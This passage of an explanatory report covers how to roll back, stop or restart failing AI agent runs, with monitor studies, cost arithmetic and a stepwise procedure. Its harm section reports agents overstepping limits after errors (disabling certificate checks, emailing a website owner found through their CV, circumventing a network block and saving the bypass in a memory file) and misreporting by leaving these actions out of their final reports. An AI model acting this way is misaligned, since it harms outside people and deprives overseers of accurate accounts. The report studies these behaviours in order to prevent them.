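AgentRewind restores only the working folder, so network requests, calls to outside services and changes in processes elsewhere are not undone. Even within the folder, it doesn't restore files that hold secrets, and if the folder is a version-control repository, the agent's commits remain after the files are restored. Only two of MettleBench's 82 tasks use a repository as the working folder, but many ordinary coding projects do, so the leftover commits would probably matter more in practice than they did in the benchmark.

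How a harness restores a checkpoint also matters when actions have outside effects. In the household and science simulations, Rollback-Induced Reflection could reset the environment and repeat every action up to the chosen point. This is harmless in a simulation, but with a real mail server it would resend every earlier email. AgentRewind avoids the problem because it reads earlier results from its log.

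Rollback can even make an outside effect more dangerous, because it removes the action from the agent's context without undoing the effect. Suppose the billing agent emails an invoice, goes wrong, and returns to a point before the email. Unless its note mentions the invoice, it will probably send another. The note should list every outside action since the checkpoint, and it would be safer for the harness to compile that list from its log than to rely on the agent's recall after it has gone wrong.

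Sometimes the log doesn't show whether an action took effect. If a payment request timed out, for example, the payment may or may not have gone through, and trying again could charge the customer twice. Zhang and Liu argue that the harness should then be able to stop the run from continuing automatically until someone has found out what happened, even when a valid checkpoint exists.

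## When is it better to stop than to attempt a rescue?

Most rescue attempts fail. Even rollback saved only 30% of the failed runs on which Zhuang and colleagues tried it, and the other attempts used more computing without finishing the task. An operator who stops such a run instead avoids the extra computing, prevents the agent from doing more damage, and gets the task back to a person sooner.

Each step takes more compute as the record grows, and later steps achieve less. In the main comparison by Zhuang and colleagues, success rates levelled off earlier for agents that carried on than for agents using any other method.

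Stopping a flagged run can end one that would have succeeded, as some of DeepSeek V3's flagged runs did. The decision therefore depends on the chance of recovery, the value of the finished task, and what the agent might do if it keeps running.

### Harm done while trying to recover

Jha and colleagues tested how agents respond to harmless errors. They gave the agents short, ordinary tasks, such as summarising a file in two sentences, in a container that simulated one of seven errors. These included a missing file, a denied permission, a missing web page and a server that refused repeated requests. The 2,000 runs with errors covered nine models and five harnesses. A language model labelled the unsafe behaviour, and its labels matched expert reviewers' labels in 96.5% of a sample.

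Agents showed unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity in 1,297 of the runs (65%). The rate varied from 92% when the server refused repeated requests to 11% when a software package was missing. The agents' final reports to the user left out about half of these behaviours. In 406 successful runs without errors, the same labelling found only three unsafe behaviours, two of them of low severity, so the errors triggered most of the unsafe behaviour.

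Some of these behaviours are fairly mild, such as turning off a certificate check to download a public file, which counts as medium severity. In a more serious case, an agent that could not download a dataset found the website owner's CV, emailed the owner to ask for the data, and then searched the owner's code repositories.

A small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8 compared normal operation with a persistence mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal. The agent showed 39 unsafe behaviours in 40 normal runs and 52 in 40 runs with the persistence mode. In one of the persistence runs, the agent looked for a dataset that did not exist, found that the network blocked the website, noted this and stopped. The mode made it continue, so it got around the block and saved instructions for doing so in a memory file that later sessions could read. It still found no data. The agent was right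 to stop when it did, and a later context reset would not have removed the instructions from the file.

The simplest way to prevent such behaviour is to limit the number of steps. Jha and colleagues calculated how many unsafe runs a limit would have stopped in time, and how many error-free successful runs it would have cut off.

| Step limit | Unsafe runs prevented (%) | Successful error-free runs cut off (%) |
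|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.8 | 49.8 |
| 5 | 50.1 | 35.5 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 4.4 |

None of these limits is attractive, and if errors are rare, they are worse than the comparison suggests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs meet an error, 65 of those turn unsafe, and all 900 runs without an error would succeed. A limit of 10 steps would then prevent 13 unsafe runs and cut off about 95 successful ones. The table also leaves out agents that met an error and dealt with it safely, and the limit would stop some of those too.

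A limit based on each task's usual length might work better, since errors made runs two to three times as long as normal. A harness could instead pause the agent when it meets a denied permission or a missing page. That would address the cause directly, but Jha and colleagues did not test it.

### What early stopping saves

In several studies, researchers have trained monitors to predict failure from the record of a run and stop the agent early. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used small language models fine-tuned on finished coding runs. At step 5 and every three steps after that, the monitor reads the agent's last three actions and their results, and estimates the probability that the run will fail. The harness ends the run if the estimate passes a threshold, which the researchers set to stop at most 5% of the successful runs in a calibration set.

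They tested the monitor on SWE-bench Verified and on part of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software tasks. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they reported.

| Benchmark and agent's model | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 of 119 | 3 of 306 | −4.5 |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 326 | +0.2 |
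| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 of 69 | 40 of 144 | −24.2 |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 of 106 | 9 of 107 | −30.6 |

The third row shows that a threshold can transfer poorly to new tasks. The monitor stopped 28% of the successful runs instead of the intended 5%, and it stopped more successful runs than failing ones. Successful runs were longer on Pro than on Verified, so the monitor checked them more often, which may partly explain the higher rate.

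Cost per solved task still fell by 24% because spending fell even faster than the number of solved tasks. Liang and colleagues express this as a break-even rule. Let g be the share of running costs that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and r the share of successes lost. Early stopping lowers the cost per solved task when

g > m + r

A monitor can predict failure well and still cost more than it saves. Claude Opus 5, monitoring Sonnet 4.6 on Verified, ranked runs by likelihood of failure better than any other monitor in the study. It avoided 16.0% of the running costs but added 44.9% in monitoring costs, and the cost per solved task rose by about a third.

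The rule also leaves out the value of a solved task. Without a monitor, the 425 GPT-5.6 Luna runs on Verified cost $28.44 in total. Using the monitor lowers the total by about $1.55, including the cost of monitoring, but loses three successes. That saves roughly 50 cents per lost success, so using the monitor is worthwhile only if a repaired software issue is worth less than that. The saving also depends heavily on a few runs. In a slightly larger set of these runs, the monitor correctly stopped eight failures, and three of them accounted for 66% of the cost avoided.

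In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a smaller monitor that reads the software issue and the agent's last eight steps. They trained it on runs of Qwen3.6-27B and applied it to four models. With a target of losing 5% of successful runs, it saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of all tokens. The highest saving was on Qwen3.6-27B, where a rule that used only the number of steps saved 11.4%.

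Monitors that read a model's internal activations can act even earlier. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on these activations and could often predict failure from the first round of interaction. Stopping the runs predicted to fail saved 13.6% to 45.0% of generated tokens when the target was to keep 95% of successes. The agents were small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, working on a crafting game and a simulated shop, so the results may not carry over to long coding runs.

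The agent can also predict its own failure. In *BAGEN* (2026), the harness ended a run when the model judged that it could no longer finish. This cut token use on failed runs by 28% to 64%, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings look larger than those of Wang and colleagues partly because the percentages exclude tokens used in successful runs.

An operator needs a lot of test data to put a firm limit on the share of successful runs lost to false stops. False stops add up over repeated checks, so Ruan and colleagues test the whole series of checks on complete runs. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor keeps at least 99% of successes, an operator needs at least 299 successful test runs, and the monitor must not stop any of them.

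### When a fresh start pays

Stopping a run doesn't have to mean giving up on the task, because the operator can start again. Computer scientists have studied this choice for randomised algorithms, whose running time varies from one attempt to the next. Let T be the time an attempt would take to finish, t the cutoff at which the operator restarts it, F(t) the chance of finishing by then, and c the cost of a reset. The expected total cost is

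E[min(T, t)] / F(t) + c(1 − F(t)) / F(t)

Here E[min(T, t)] is the average time spent on one attempt, which ends when it finishes or reaches the cutoff. On average it takes 1/F(t) attempts to get one that finishes. All but the last fail, and each failure adds the reset time.

Suppose half of all attempts finish at step 10 and the other half at step 200. Without a cutoff, the average is 105 steps. If attempts are cut off at step 10 and each reset takes the equivalent of 5 steps, the average is 10/0.5 + 5 × 0.5/0.5, or 25 steps. Restarting is faster here because a new attempt has a 50% chance of finishing in its first ten steps, while an attempt still running at step 11 has no chance of finishing in the next ten.

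Now suppose every attempt has a 2% chance of finishing at each step, however long it has already lasted. An old attempt is then as likely to finish in the next step as a new one. Without a cutoff, finishing takes 50 steps on average. With a cutoff at step 10, it still takes an average of 50 working steps, plus about 22 steps for resets. Restarting is even worse if the chance of finishing rises with time, as it does when an agent is steadily building something.

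In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman studied the best cutoffs for restarts. As *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) summarises their result, a single fixed cutoff is optimal if the distribution of running times is known, and a sequence of different cutoffs works well if it isn't. Not knowing the distribution increases the running time by at most a logarithmic factor over the best possible strategy, according to *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023). That paper notes that restarting can be slower than carrying on, for example when every attempt takes the same time.

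This theory assumes that every attempt would eventually succeed and that attempts are independent. Neither assumption is safe for agents, because some tasks are beyond the model and every new attempt faces the same task. Each failure is therefore evidence that the model can't solve the task. Suppose a model can solve 80% of tasks, with a 50% chance on each attempt, and can never solve the other 20%. Its chance of success is 40% on the first attempt, 33% after one failure, 25% after two and 17% after three. If an attempt costs 10 and a finished task is worth 50, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20%, so the operator should stop after three failures.

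#### What the half-life results say about restarts

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) examined results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. He found that the results roughly fit a model with a constant failure rate for each minute a person would need to do the task. Under this model, an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks.

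Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted another researcher's analysis, which applied a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to the METR data. The curve's parameter k is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls as the task goes on. Estimates of k for agents were around 0.6. At that value, the agent in the example would succeed on about 35% of two-hour tasks.

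The forum post *on economics of a s i agents* argues that a falling failure rate counts against restarts, because each fresh agent would go back to the high initial rate. But Ord's 2025 paper notes that the rate could appear to fall even if it were constant within each task. Hard tasks cause failures early, so the agents that get further are mostly working on easier ones. If that explains the pattern, a fresh agent on the same task would face the same failure rate as the one it replaced.

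More importantly, these curves describe how success varies with task length. A restart decision depends on how the chance of finishing a given task changes as a run continues, which the curves don't measure.

Wang and colleagues tested a rule that stops runs based only on the number of steps. At its strictest setting, it stopped about 10% of Qwen3.6-27B's runs. Of those, 67% would have failed, compared with 33% of all runs. A run that has already gone on this long is therefore less likely to succeed than an average one. But hard issues also take longer, and a new attempt would face the same issue. When the researchers gave the runs flagged by their full monitor a fresh start, the overall success rate rose by only 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points across three models and two alarm settings.

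### Choosing by expected value

The first example uses the recovery rates from Zhuang and colleagues, with invented costs. Carrying on has an 8% chance of completing the task and costs 5. Rollback has a 30% chance and costs 10. If the finished task is worth V, the expected gains are

carry on: 0.08V − 5

rollback: 0.30V − 10

Stopping gains and costs nothing.

| Value of the finished task | Stop | Carry on | Rollback |
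|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | −3.4 | −4.0 |
| 40 | 0 | −1.8 | +2.0 |
| 100 | 0 | +3.0 | +20.0 |

Stopping is the best choice when V is below about 33, and rollback is best above that. Carrying on is never the best choice, because it beats stopping only when V is above 62.5, and rollback is already much better than stopping at that point.

The break-even value of 33 is uncertain because the 30% success rate comes from 15 successes in 50 runs. A 95% interval for the true rate is about 19% to 44%, so the break-even value could be anywhere from 23 to 52.

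A small risk of harm can also make stopping the better choice. At a value of 40, rollback gains only 2 on average, so a 5% chance of causing damage worth 40 would cancel the gain.

The comparison changes if a person will finish the task whenever the agent fails. The task gets done either way, so its value doesn't affect the choice. A rollback succeeds 30% of the time, and when it does, it saves the person's work. If the attempt costs 10, it is worthwhile only if the person's work would cost more than about 33. If a developer could supply a missing configuration file in two minutes, the agent should stop and ask for it.

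The second example concerns false alarms. Suppose a context reset raises the success rate of stuck runs from 8% to 30% and lowers that of healthy runs from 80% to 70%. No one has measured these effects for a reset, so the 30% is borrowed from rollback and the loss for healthy runs is invented. If a share q of the flagged runs are really stuck, a reset raises average success when

0.22q > 0.10(1 − q)

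which means when q is above 31%. In the earlier calculation with 2% of runs stuck, resets would therefore do harm at the detector's 22% of correct flags, but would pay off at the 56% reached with a second model's check.

Wang and colleagues provide real figures for a similar choice. Over 500 test runs of Qwen3.6-27B, their most sensitive alarm flagged 194, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have passed. These counts are calculated from their percentages. They compared a full restart that carried nothing over with one that offered the new agent the stopped agent's code changes, which it could inspect, apply or ignore.

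| After the alarm | Failing runs rescued | Passing runs lost | Net change | Share of correct flags needed to break even (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart with nothing carried over | 23 | 22 | +1 | 58 |
| Restart with the earlier changes on offer | 33 | 7 | +26 | 23 |

About 59% of the flags were correct, so the gains from a plain restart barely offset the losses. Offering the restarted agent the earlier changes helped mainly in runs the monitor had stopped by mistake, where the code was often nearly right. This raised the overall success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, but used 44% more tokens than running each task once without a monitor, compared with 18% more for the plain restart.

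So a better rescue can make up for an unreliable detector. The test covered only 100 issues, with five runs each, and the two other models gained less, only 3 to 4 points.

### A graded procedure

The following steps put the evidence and the arithmetic in order. The harness should pause the agent during the first two.

1. Confirm the flag with a progress check, such as running the tests in a coding task. If the agent is making progress, let it continue. There is good evidence that a flag alone is too weak a reason to act, but the choice of check is a matter of judgement.

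2. Check for harm. Search the log for actions outside the task, such as emails, changed permissions or attempts to get around a block. If there are any, skip the rescue and call a person. The results of Jha and colleagues are a strong reason to read the log instead of asking the agent, which often leaves such actions out. How serious an action must be before the run has to end is a judgement.

3. Preserve verified work. Save the files, the log and a list of outside actions, and mark which parts of the work have passed a check. If the agent was partway through an edit and the second step found no harm, let it finish the edit first. At the most sensitive alarm setting, Wang and colleagues lost 8.8% of the wrongly stopped runs when they waited for the edits to settle and 18.8% when they stopped at once. At a stricter setting, waiting made almost no difference to the overall success rate. The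 evidence for waiting is therefore limited, and the rest of this step is common sense.

4. Choose the response. If the agent has damaged files, restore both the files and the context to a point before the damage, and add a note about what went wrong. This choice has experimental support. If the files are sound but the agent keeps repeating itself, try a fresh context with notes that someone or something has checked. That is a judgement, because no one has compared such a reset with the alternatives after a meltdown. If the task needs a permission, a file or an ability that the agent lacks, no rescue will supply it, so go straight to the last step.

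5. Limit the number of rescues. One or two seems a sensible default, with another only if the last attempt revealed something new. The principle follows from the falling chance of success after each failure, but the number is a judgement. It should be higher for valuable tasks and zero for cheap ones.

6. Stop and report. The report should say what works, what the agent changed, what it did outside its own files according to the log, and what blocked it. The format is a judgement. For the billing agent, two sentences might be enough: the agent rewrote the date function, but the test can't confirm the repair until someone supplies the missing configuration file. The agent also ran several unrelated searches and left a file of notes that nobody needs.
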